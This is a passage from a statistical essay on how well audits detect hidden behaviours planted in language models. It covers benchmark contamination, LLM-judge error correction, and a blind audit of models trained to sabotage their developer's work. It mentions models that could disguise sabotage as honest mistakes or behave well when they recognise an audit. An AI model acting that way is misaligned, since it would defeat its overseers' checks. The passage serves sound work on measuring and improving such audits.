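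The calculation has to come before the result, or at least not depend on it. Suppose the team gets its 16 hits, fails to rule out 0.60 (p = 0.051), and then calculates the study's power by treating the observed 0.80 as the true value. It gets 41 percent again, and might conclude that the study was too small to detect a real difference. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles recommending such calculations in 19 scientific journals and showed that they add nothing. For a simple one-sided test,

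p-value = 1 − Φ(z)

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

where z is the test statistic and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. Anyone who knows the p-value can work out the observed power without looking at the data. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50 percent and a p-value of 0.20 always gives about 21 percent. In this kind of test, therefore, a non-significant result never comes with high observed power, and nobody can use high observed power to argue that an effect is absent. The confidence interval answers the question the team actually has, which is what sensitivities its results are compatible with.

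### A study that reports what it could have found

Publishing a procedure's power for effects of stated sizes can still be useful. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) does this for an audit of benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Without looking inside the model, the audit compares accuracy on the public wording of each question with accuracy on two new wordings, because a model that memorised the public wording should do better on it.

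Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on two benchmarks and reported contamination in none of the ten combinations. They had decided in advance to report it only if two confidence intervals excluded zero. The first was for the difference in accuracy. The second also allowed for any difficulty added by rewording, which they estimated from a small set of private questions that no model could have seen.

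To find out how informative the ten negative results were, they simulated thousands of audits from their own data, adding an advantage for the public wording. The table gives the share of simulated audits that detected this advantage with 200 questions from GSM8K (a set of school arithmetic problems) and 60 private questions.

| Planted advantage | First interval alone | Both intervals |
|---|---|---|
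| 5 points | 53% | 0% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% |
| 15 points | 100% | 23% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% |

The first interval is sensitive, but the rule used to decide what the paper could claim would detect a ten-point advantage only 5 percent of the time. In return, it raises a false alarm in at most 0.4 percent of simulated audits with no advantage. With 800 public questions and 200 private ones, the rule would detect a ten-point advantage 58 percent of the time.

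These rates apply only to an advantage tied to the exact wording. In a separate experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on the public wording of 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the public wording and 19 points on new wordings, compared with questions left out of training. The audit measures only the difference, about 6 points, so it would miss most of the contamination in these models.

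A table like this describes the audit, and using it to set an upper limit for a particular model would be a mistake. Hoenig and Heisey give an example of a study that had a 97 percent chance of detecting an effect of 4 and detected nothing, yet its confidence interval still included 4. Opoku and Banahene also report the intervals. For Phi-3-mini, the observed advantage on GSM8K was 1.8 points, and the first interval extended to about 5. That interval is a better guide than the table to how large the model's advantage could be.

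Someone validating an interpretability test could publish the same kind of table, with a row for each strength of planted behaviour. The detection rates would have to come from the full hit rule, including any human review, and not from its most sensitive part alone.

### Many runs on a few behaviours

All of these formulas assume independent cases. The DTD Handbook warns that the sample size is the number of different cracks, not the number of inspections. If an inspector misses one of 29 cracks, inspecting all 29 again doesn't produce a sample of 58, because a crack that is hard to find the first time will probably be hard to find again.

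AuditBench's 896 runs per tool cover only 14 behaviours, with 64 runs on each. Some behaviours were far easier to find than others, so runs on the same behaviour clearly tend to have similar outcomes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a standard correction for this, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of cases = n / design effect

Here m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. ρ is 0 if runs on the same behaviour are no more alike than runs on different behaviours, and 1 if runs on the same behaviour always agree. Nobody has published ρ for AuditBench. If it is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.5 = 32.5, and the 896 runs are equivalent to about 28 independent cases. They would be equivalent to about 123 if ρ were 0.1, and 14 if it were 1.

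This widens the interval around the chat-only hit rate of 35.5 percent. Treating all 896 runs as independent gives an interval of roughly 32 to 39 percent, while the Wilson interval for 28 effective cases is roughly 20 to 54 percent. The wider interval is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects a variance, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls putting the effective number of cases into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic.

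More runs per model would barely narrow the interval. With ρ at 0.5, a single run on each of the 56 models would count as about 22 independent cases, 16 runs on each count as just under 28, and a million on each would count as 28. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also finds diminishing returns from repeated runs, since they reduce only the noise within each case. The researchers would have to plant new behaviours to narrow the interval much further.

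The correlation can exceed 0.5. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured a median of 0.74 when language models attempted the same coding problems five times each. Accounting for this correlation made the intervals about twice as wide as treating every run as a separate case. The same problem affects probes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) redrew its audit data eight times and trained eight probes on each draw. Treating the 64 probes as independent would have made the intervals too narrow by a median factor of 2.1.

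The right correction depends on whether the claim covers only the cases tested or also others like them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* points out that for claims about only the problems in the benchmark, the simple interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because it treats stable differences in difficulty between problems as noise. Similarly, 896 runs can measure quite precisely how often this investigator succeeds on these 56 models, but they give a much less precise estimate for other behaviours of the same general kind, which is usually what people want to know.

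### Comparing two tools on the same models

Researchers can compare two tools using fewer known cases if they try both on the same models. Suppose the invented team's test finds 16 of the 20 planted models and plain chat finds 10. If the team had used a different set of 20 models for each method, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.096 by Fisher's exact test). Now suppose it used the same 20 models, and the test found all 10 that chat found plus 6 more. If the methods were equally good, each model found by only one of them would be equally likely to have been found by either. The p-value is then the probability that all 6 would favor the same method, which is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 0.031.

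The hit rates alone aren't enough for this calculation. If chat had found 2 models that the test missed, the totals could still be 16 and 10, but the test would have found 8 that chat missed, and the p-value would rise to 0.11. A paper that compares tools should therefore report how many models each tool found that the other missed.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran every tool on the same models, so they can compare tools in pairs, but with only 14 behaviours the comparisons are weak. Their two strongest white-box tools, activation oracles and one form of steering, each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14. A fair coin comes up heads at least 8 times in 14 tosses about 40 percent of the time, so 8 wins are little evidence that either tool is better than chat. Counting wins ignores how large they were, so an analysis of the differences in hit rates could be more sensitive.

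Pairing also can't remove real differences in which behaviours each tool is good at detecting. When the investigator could read transcripts from Petri, an automated agent that tests models in conversation, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. It identified concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. The overall hit rates, 30.9 percent with Petri and 35.5 percent without, are fairly close because these large differences nearly cancel. A new set of behaviours could easily reverse which tool has the higher rate.

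### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein and colleagues had only five models in their blind audit, all versions of one internal Anthropic model. The researchers had trained three to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and the other two were benign. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher who didn't know which models were the saboteurs then had two hours to examine the results. The audit was mainly behavioural, since the evidence came from what the models wrote and did, including their written reasoning, and not from their activations.

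The human classified all five models correctly. The automated agent's own summaries and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs.

If a method catches three out of three saboteurs, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on its sensitivity is only 37 percent, because a method with that sensitivity would catch all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ = 0.05). If it raises no false alarms on two benign models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78 percent. The agent's result of one out of three has an exact interval of 1 to 91 percent. Even these limits assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for models that share a parent and similar training data.

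The counts can't show that the human improved on the agent either. The human and the agent disagreed on two saboteurs, and the human was right both times, which would happen one time in four by chance. Treutlein and colleagues have better evidence than the counts, because they traced the agent's failure to its last step. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost this information when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report. The human found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

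Treutlein and colleagues say the result suggests their audit would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The title of their post, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, makes a smaller claim that a single catch could support. The claim about current Claude models depends on how blatant the evidence was. The human auditor found several clear examples of sabotage in each of the three models, and it's reasonable to expect another equally blatant saboteur to leave similar evidence. That could justify more confidence than a lower bound of 0.37, but it doesn't provide a detection rate. To claim 90 percent sensitivity by NASA's standard, even for overt saboteurs, the auditors would have to catch 29 out of 29.

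The limits Treutlein and colleagues report are more about the kind of saboteur than the number. They expect much more difficulty with models that do slightly worse work in ways that look like honest mistakes, and they note that a model might behave well whenever it recognises an audit. The three saboteurs were also easier to catch because they misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. However, the benign models in the study made detection harder because they behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

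## Correcting for unchecked cases and an imperfect answer key

The calculations so far assume that researchers know the true status of every case. But checking a case can take hours, so researchers check flagged cases more often than unflagged ones. This causes an error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity called verification bias.

### Scaling up the checked sample

Suppose a tool looks for sparse autoencoder features that influence whether a model refuses a request. It flags 100 of 1,000 features. A researcher tests all 100 by removing each one and watching the model's replies, and finds that 60 are real, meaning they influence refusals. The researcher has time to test only 90 of the 900 unflagged features, and finds that 3 are real.

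| | Real | Not real | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 87 | 810 | 900 |

Among the checked features, sensitivity is 60/63, or 95 percent, and specificity is 87/127, or 69 percent. These figures can't both be right for all 1,000 features, because the sensitivity is right only if none of the 810 unchecked features is real, and the specificity only if all of them are.

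Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Since 3 of the 90 checked features in the unflagged group are real, we would expect about 30 of all 900 to be real. That makes 90 real features in total, of which the tool found 60, so sensitivity falls to 67 percent. Specificity rises to 870/910, or 96 percent. If f is the share of cases the tool flags, the corrected sensitivity is

Sensitivity = f × PPV / [f × PPV + (1 − f) × (1 − NPV)]

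The correction works because the predictive values describe the flagged and unflagged groups separately, so checking a larger share of one group doesn't distort either value.

The correction can be much larger than in this example. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a study of a heart scan in which correction lowered the scan's sensitivity from 98 to 65 percent and raised its specificity from 13 to 67 percent. Doctors use the scan to help decide whether to order the definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries.

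Medical researchers often overlooked verification bias in the past. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, summarises four reviews published between 1980 and 1995. One found unrecognised verification bias in 26 percent of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another found it in at least a third of 54 paediatric studies. The other two found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of coronary artery disease and in 54 percent of 112 studies from major medical journals. These counts measure how often the bias occurred, but not how much it changed the results.

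Interpretability researchers do something similar when they judge an autoencoder feature by the texts that activate it. If all of those texts are about tax law, the feature looks like a tax law detector, but the researchers haven't looked for any texts about tax law that fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Many features that were easy to interpret often failed to activate. Human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the originals, so bad examples don't fully explain the failures.

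### What the correction assumes

Scaling up from 90 features to 900 assumes that the checked features are representative of the unflagged ones. If the researcher picked the 90 because they looked suspicious, the correction will probably overestimate the number of missed features. If the researcher picked the ones that were easiest to test, it could be wrong in either direction. The researcher can't tell from the data whether the 90 are representative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) points out that one has to know why the results are missing, which depends on how researchers ran the study.

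A prostate cancer study shows how badly the assumption can fail. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed 403 men who had each had three screening tests. Doctors advised a biopsy for any man with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because a separate computer program had spotted a lesion on his MRI scan. Simple scaling would apply his result to the other 220, so it would count either all of them or none of them as having significant cancer. Day and colleagues recommend verifying a random sample of people who test negative.

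Without the assumption, the researcher can still calculate worst-case bounds by supposing that all of the 810 unchecked features are real, or that none are:

Lowest sensitivity = 60 / (63 + 810) = 7 percent

Highest sensitivity = 60 / 63 = 95 percent

Specificity is between 69 and 96 percent. The sensitivity bounds are too wide to be useful, but we can't justify narrower ones without knowing how the researcher chose the 90 features.

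Choosing the 90 features at random would make the bounds much narrower without any extra tests. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 90 is 1.1 to 9.3 percent, which corresponds to between 10 and 84 real features among the 900. Sensitivity is then between about 42 and 85 percent, which is still a wide range. Even if none of the 90 had been real, there could be about 30 real features among the 900, and sensitivity could be as low as 67 percent.

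Random checks take a lot of work when the unflagged group is huge. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that language models know but don't express, used a language-model judge to grade answers. For one type of fact, 669 answers matched the reference answer exactly. The judge accepted another 2,887, and the researchers checked 135 of these by hand and found 129 correct. From this they estimated that about 2,757 of the accepted answers were correct, for a total of about 3,426 with the exact matches. But the judge also rejected 311,324 answers. To show that it missed at most 1 percent of the correct answers, the researchers would need to show that at most about 35 of the rejected ones, or one in 9,000, were correct. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take a random sample of about 27,000 rejected answers with no correct ones among them. *Inside-Out* estimates that the judge's sensitivity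 is close to 100 percent but acknowledges that it is probably slightly lower.

A researcher can make such checks more efficient by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. In the refusal example, they could check 50 of the 100 unflagged features with the highest scores and 40 of the other 800. Each real feature found would count as 2 in the first group and 20 in the second. The estimated number of missed features is unbiased if the researcher samples at random within each group, but a single real feature found in the second group would raise it by 20.

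### Different checks for flagged and unflagged cases

Researchers may give unflagged cases a quicker check than flagged ones instead of leaving most of them unchecked. This is called differential verification. For example, they could test flagged features by removing them but judge unflagged ones by reading the texts that activate them. Suppose the tool flags 60 real features and misses 30. If the quicker check recognises only half of the missed features, the researchers will count 15 and estimate the sensitivity as 60/75, or 80 percent, when it is really 60/90, or 67 percent.

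Pavlou and colleagues say that checking flagged cases more accurately than unflagged ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high, while Stahlmann and colleagues say the bias can go either way. Both can be right, because the direction of the bias depends on the errors the weaker check makes. If that check recognised all 30 missed features but also accepted 5 percent of the 870 that aren't real, the researcher would count about 44 extra misses and estimate sensitivity at only 45 percent.

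A study of a lung scan for blood clots handled unchecked cases sensibly. According to Pavlou and colleagues, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray test. Doctors followed the other 74 for a year and saw no sign of a clot. The negative predictive value was 91 percent for the 57 patients alone and 96 percent for all 131. The investigators reported both figures and concluded that the true value lay between them, possibly closer to 96 percent.

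Another option is a composite reference standard, which combines several imperfect checks by a rule fixed in advance. The researcher might count a feature as real if at least two of three checks find an effect. Requiring only one positive check would catch more real features but also accept more false ones. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, advises leaving the test under evaluation out of the composite, because including it makes the test look more accurate than it is. In interpretability, the tool being tested can easily influence the reference standard if the person deciding what a feature does has already read the tool's description of it.

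The same review warns against discrepancy analysis, in which researchers recheck only the cases where the test and the answer key disagree. In the invented validation study, the team might recheck only the 2 flagged controls and the 4 planted models that the test missed. This can turn apparent errors into successes, but it can't reveal new errors, because the team doesn't look at cases where the test and the key agree. Sensitivity and specificity can therefore only rise or stay the same, even if the team settles each disagreement by tossing a coin. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well reduces the problem, though Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether this is enough.

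### When the answer key is wrong

If researchers have checked every case but the answer key contains mistakes, the effect on the test's apparent accuracy depends on whether the test makes the same mistakes.

Broemeling gives an example with 200 patients, half of whom have a disease. The new test has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 70 percent. The reference standard misses 20 of the 100 sick patients and makes no other errors. If the two tests err independently, the new test flags 16 of those 20 patients, and the researchers count these correct results as false alarms. The new test's apparent specificity drops to 74/120, or 62 percent, while its apparent sensitivity stays at 80 percent.

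Suppose both tests miss the same 20 sick patients. The new test flags all 80 patients that the reference standard classifies as sick, so its apparent sensitivity is 100 percent. Its apparent specificity rises to 90/120, or 75 percent. The shared errors make the test look better on both measures, although its real accuracy hasn't changed.

Probes can share errors with their answer key because researchers often train and score them on labels from the same judge. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) raises this concern about probes that detect factual errors, since a probe could learn the judge's habits rather than what makes an answer wrong. The researchers compared their judge with human labels and found that it missed 0.46 percent of incorrect answers but marked 8.5 percent of correct ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A probe could therefore score well partly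 by detecting hedging. The judge's real error rate may be higher, because the comparison left out 147 of 2,000 answers that the judge first called wrong and then, on a second look, right.

### Correcting a judge's hit rate

Suppose a language-model judge like AuditBench's reports hits in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. People have labelled some other runs, and on these the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent for true hits and a specificity of 85 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction for this in 1978:

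True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 33 percent

Suppose 333 of the 1,000 runs are true hits. The judge accepts about 300 of them. It also accepts 15 percent of the 667 misses, or about 100, for a total of about 400. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 60 percent and too low when it is above. The raw figure also understates differences between tools, showing a true gain of 10 points as 7.5.

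The corrected rate needs an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive one from the variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where p is the observed rate in n runs, θ is the corrected rate, and people have labelled m₁ true hits and m₀ misses. With 100 labelled runs of each kind and a small-sample adjustment, the 95 percent interval is about 25 to 41 percent, assuming independent runs. Judging millions more runs would narrow it only to about 26 to 40, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labelling effort. Here the best split would be about 140 misses and 60 hits, since most runs are misses and the judge's specificity therefore matters more.

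If the researchers know only that the judge's sensitivity is at least 90 percent and its specificity at least 85 percent, they can still bound the true rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that it must lie between (0.40 + 0.85 − 1)/0.85, or 29 percent, and 0.40/0.90, or 44 percent. The lower bound applies if the judge never misses a hit, and the upper bound if it never accepts a miss. These bounds don't account for sampling error.

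The correction can't help when the judge reports no defects, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of an AI agent's conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. A clearly negative result is still a useful sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

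### Reusing a judge's error rates

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. In the example J is 0.75, so correction makes any error in the observed rate a third larger. If J were 0.1, correction would make the error ten times larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how correction can fail, using two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so no single correction could suit both. Correcting each model separately gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

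The method is robust if only the proportion of hits differs between the labelled cases and the new ones, but not if the new cases are harder to judge. Lee and colleagues present it more broadly, as robust to differences between the two sets. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded AI agents' work on websites. The judges' sensitivity was 84 to 88 percent on the shortest third of the records and 18 to 48 percent on the longest third, although length may not be the only cause. If the judge in the invented example had a sensitivity of 50 percent instead of 90 percent on long investigations, the same 40 percent of reported hits would mean a true rate of 71 percent, not 33 percent.

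Having people label a random sample of the runs being evaluated avoids this problem. Suppose they label 200 of the 1,000 runs and find hits in 32 percent. The judge reports hits in 38 percent of those 200 and in 40 percent of all 1,000, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few hits. An estimator that Fiedler tested, called PPI++, adjusts for this:

Estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in all runs − judge's rate in sample)

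With λ = 0.7, close to the best value here, the estimate is 32 + 0.7 × 2 = 33.4 percent. A poor judge gets a λ near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology example, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

Ameur and colleagues recommend random human checks as the default whenever there is a budget for them. In their simulated comparison of four agents, reusing one pair of error rates gave success rates with average errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. A related estimator that used random human checks kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent.

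Researchers who reuse error rates should report them. Fiedler asks for the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, and a statement of whether different models share the same rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) comes close to this standard. It used a language model to judge whether the comments in each of 65,704 pairs, drawn from reviews of scientific papers, made similar points. It reports the model's sensitivity (87.1 percent) and specificity (96.8 percent) on 164 labelled pairs, and intervals that allow for uncertainty in both. It also notes that no labelled pair compared two human reviewers, so applying the same rates to such pairs is "a plausible but untested assumption".

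### Estimating accuracy with no answer key

If there is no trustworthy key, researchers can run several imperfect tests on the same cases and infer the accuracy of each from how often they agree. Latent class models do this by treating the true status of each case as an unobserved variable. The simplest version assumes that the tests err independently among cases with the same true status, so any agreement beyond chance must come from the true status.

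With three yes-or-no tests, there are eight possible patterns of results. Their frequencies supply seven independent numbers, enough to solve for seven unknowns: the base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. (Two tests supply three numbers for five unknowns.) Let c₁₂ be the share of cases that tests 1 and 2 both flag, minus the share expected if their results were unrelated. If π is the base rate and J₁ and J₂ are the tests' values of Youden's J, then

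c₁₂ = π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂

The other two pairs give similar equations, and the frequency with which all three tests flag the same case helps to determine π.

Suppose half of a group of models have a hidden behaviour, and three tools each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent. If the tools err independently, each pair flags the same model 34 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The difference of 0.09 gives J = 0.6, the correct value. If instead the tools always make the same mistakes, each pair flags the same model 50 percent of the time, the difference is 0.25, and the equations give J = 1. All three tools then appear perfect, although each misclassifies a fifth of the models.

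Interpretability tools may well make errors on the same cases. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests often do this because they measure the same substance in the body. A probe, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle may all read the same layer of the same network, and if the information isn't there, all three will miss it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on activations from a model with a secret word became worse at reporting that word, so two oracles with similar training could also miss the same things.

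Panels of language-model judges have the same weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the judges share training data and model families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges provide two effective votes. It compares the accuracy of a panel's majority vote with that of a simulated panel in which each judge makes its usual errors independently, allowing for the difficulty of each question.

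Wrongly assuming independence can also make the best test look less accurate than it is. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four similar blood tests and one unrelated laboratory culture, which had the highest specificity. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, a model that assumed independence underestimated the culture's specificity. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true value in only 8 percent of simulations. If all four blood tests miss an infected patient and the culture is positive, the model tends to count the culture result as a false positive. A team that combined four activation-reading tools with one good behavioural test could make the same mistake.

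Models that allow for shared errors did much better in the simulations, but researchers have to decide which errors the tests share. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 patients in Thailand tested for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. They estimated the sensitivity of culture at 61 percent assuming the tests erred independently, 74 percent assuming the blood tests shared errors only in uninfected patients, and 67 percent assuming the blood tests shared errors in everyone. The last model fitted these data best, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions all fitted well and gave different answers. Chen and colleagues prove that if the errors can be related in any way, the results are compatible with any base rate from 0 to 100 percent.

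Asking the same judge again doesn't solve the problem either, because its repeated answers to one question tend to share errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) offers a model for such repeated ratings, but advises checking the judge against a small labelled sample first. If the judge is weak and the goal is to estimate a rate, the paper recommends spending the budget on more human labels instead of more ratings.

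## Why a hit rate on planted cases may not carry over to real ones

Even if the invented team checked every case against an error-free answer key, its sensitivity of 0.80 would still describe only planted behaviours, not the ones that arise in ordinary training. Doctors face the same problem when their patients differ from the people in a test's validation study.

Sensitivity and specificity can change when the mix of easy and hard cases changes, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. Many diseases come in degrees, and most test errors occur in people close to the line between sick and healthy. A pregnancy test would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the general population, because the clinic sees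 few women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97 percent. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. If 10 percent of a family doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, the first study's figures imply that a patient who tests positive has a 78 percent chance of being infected, while the second study's figures imply only a 50 percent chance.

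In a case-control study, researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately. Pavlou and colleagues warn that the patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite a 1999 review of 184 studies in which case-control designs overestimated a test's performance threefold.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analysed another 487 studies. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio:

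DOR = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

The invented test has an odds ratio of (16 × 28) / (2 × 4) = 56. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as those of studies that recruited everyone from one group of patients. However, only five studies, covering two tests, compared severe cases with healthy controls, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. In 37 other case-control studies, the odds ratios were 1.1 times as high as in the single-group studies, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.4. The inflation may therefore come mostly from choosing extreme cases rather than from recruiting the two groups separately, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

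A study of planted models and clean controls is a case-control study too. If the invented team's odds ratio were three times too high, and all of the error came from the sensitivity, the true sensitivity would be 0.57 instead of 0.80. If the odds ratio were only 1.1 times too high, the true sensitivity would be 0.78. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether planted behaviours are unusually easy to detect.

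### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers make most model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on texts that all concern the planted behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this makes many of them easy to recognise. They took 33 model organisms and ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each one and through the model it came from. For each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference in activations:

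δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

The researchers decoded δ into a list of tokens, and also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. One fine-tuned model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers added δ and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

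An AI investigator that saw these outputs and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 30 of the 33 organisms, or 91 percent. The best investigator without the outputs could ask 50 questions and identified the subject for 39 percent. The hit rule was lenient. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, naming cake baking was enough. When a hit required specific details, the rates were 30 percent with the outputs and 1 percent without them.

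Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes no matter what it is reading. To check this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

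Broad chat training left minimal traces or none. A test that relies on such traces could therefore find nearly all narrowly trained model organisms but miss nearly every behaviour that arose in broad training.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues measured how much a hit rate depends on the way researchers plant a behaviour. They used seven methods to plant each of three harmless behaviours in two models with about a billion weights each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The behaviours were treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

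Six of the seven methods start from a finished chat model. Szablewski and colleagues trained it on example conversations, on documents that express the behaviour, or, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), on pairs of replies in which only the preferred one shows the behaviour. They used each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, is more realistic. OLMo's developers published their training data, so the researchers could rerun the DPO stage of its original training with the behaviour present in less than 2.5 percent of the pairs. For Gemma, they added a similar stage. Including repeats and a second dataset for the submarines, they trained 61 models.

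They also made 96 distilled models. Each started as a clean copy of one base model and learned from replies written by a "teacher" that had the behaviour and was built on the other base model. Most teachers had the behaviour from training, and a few were ordinary models instructed to show it.

A behaviour that appears more often is usually easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often. On relevant prompts, the trained models showed the cake beliefs in roughly 30 percent of replies, the preference for Italian food in 12 percent and the submarines in 75 percent. AuditBench's hit rates also differed by training method, but its models were not matched in this way.

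In the main test, an activation oracle described how a model's activations on unrelated prompts differed from those of a reference model without the behaviour. An AI investigator read the descriptions and tried to name the behaviour, and judges compared its answer with the truth. Accuracy is the share of verdicts in the investigator's favour, not the share of models detected. Each model's accuracy comes from whichever of two layers gave the better result.

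| Models | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Trained models made by integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained by DPO | 5.6% |

The averages leave out a few models, mainly those whose fixation on submarines was too easy to guess from their ordinary replies. For every behaviour on both base models, students averaged 5.3 to 55.0 percentage points lower than trained models. To estimate how often an answer would count as correct by chance, the researchers applied the judge for one behaviour to models with a different behaviour. The upper bounds on this rate were between 0 and 6.4 percent, which is low compared with 41.1 percent but not with 5.6 percent.

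Szablewski and colleagues suggest that trained models are easier to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's replies, which express the behaviour in the teacher's usual manner. But distillation doesn't always hide a behaviour. Students of the teachers that merely followed instructions were among the easier to read. Some of these students also showed the behaviour in unrelated replies, though, which makes the comparison unfair.

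The other three techniques were activation steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. For the submarine models based on OLMo, the researchers added up the probability that the logit lens gave to relevant tokens. At the best layer, this total averaged 0.687 for the model trained on conversations alone and 0.034 for the integrated one. Weaker behaviour can't explain the integrated model's lower score, because it mentioned submarines slightly more often, in 80.5 percent of replies to military prompts against 75.2 percent.

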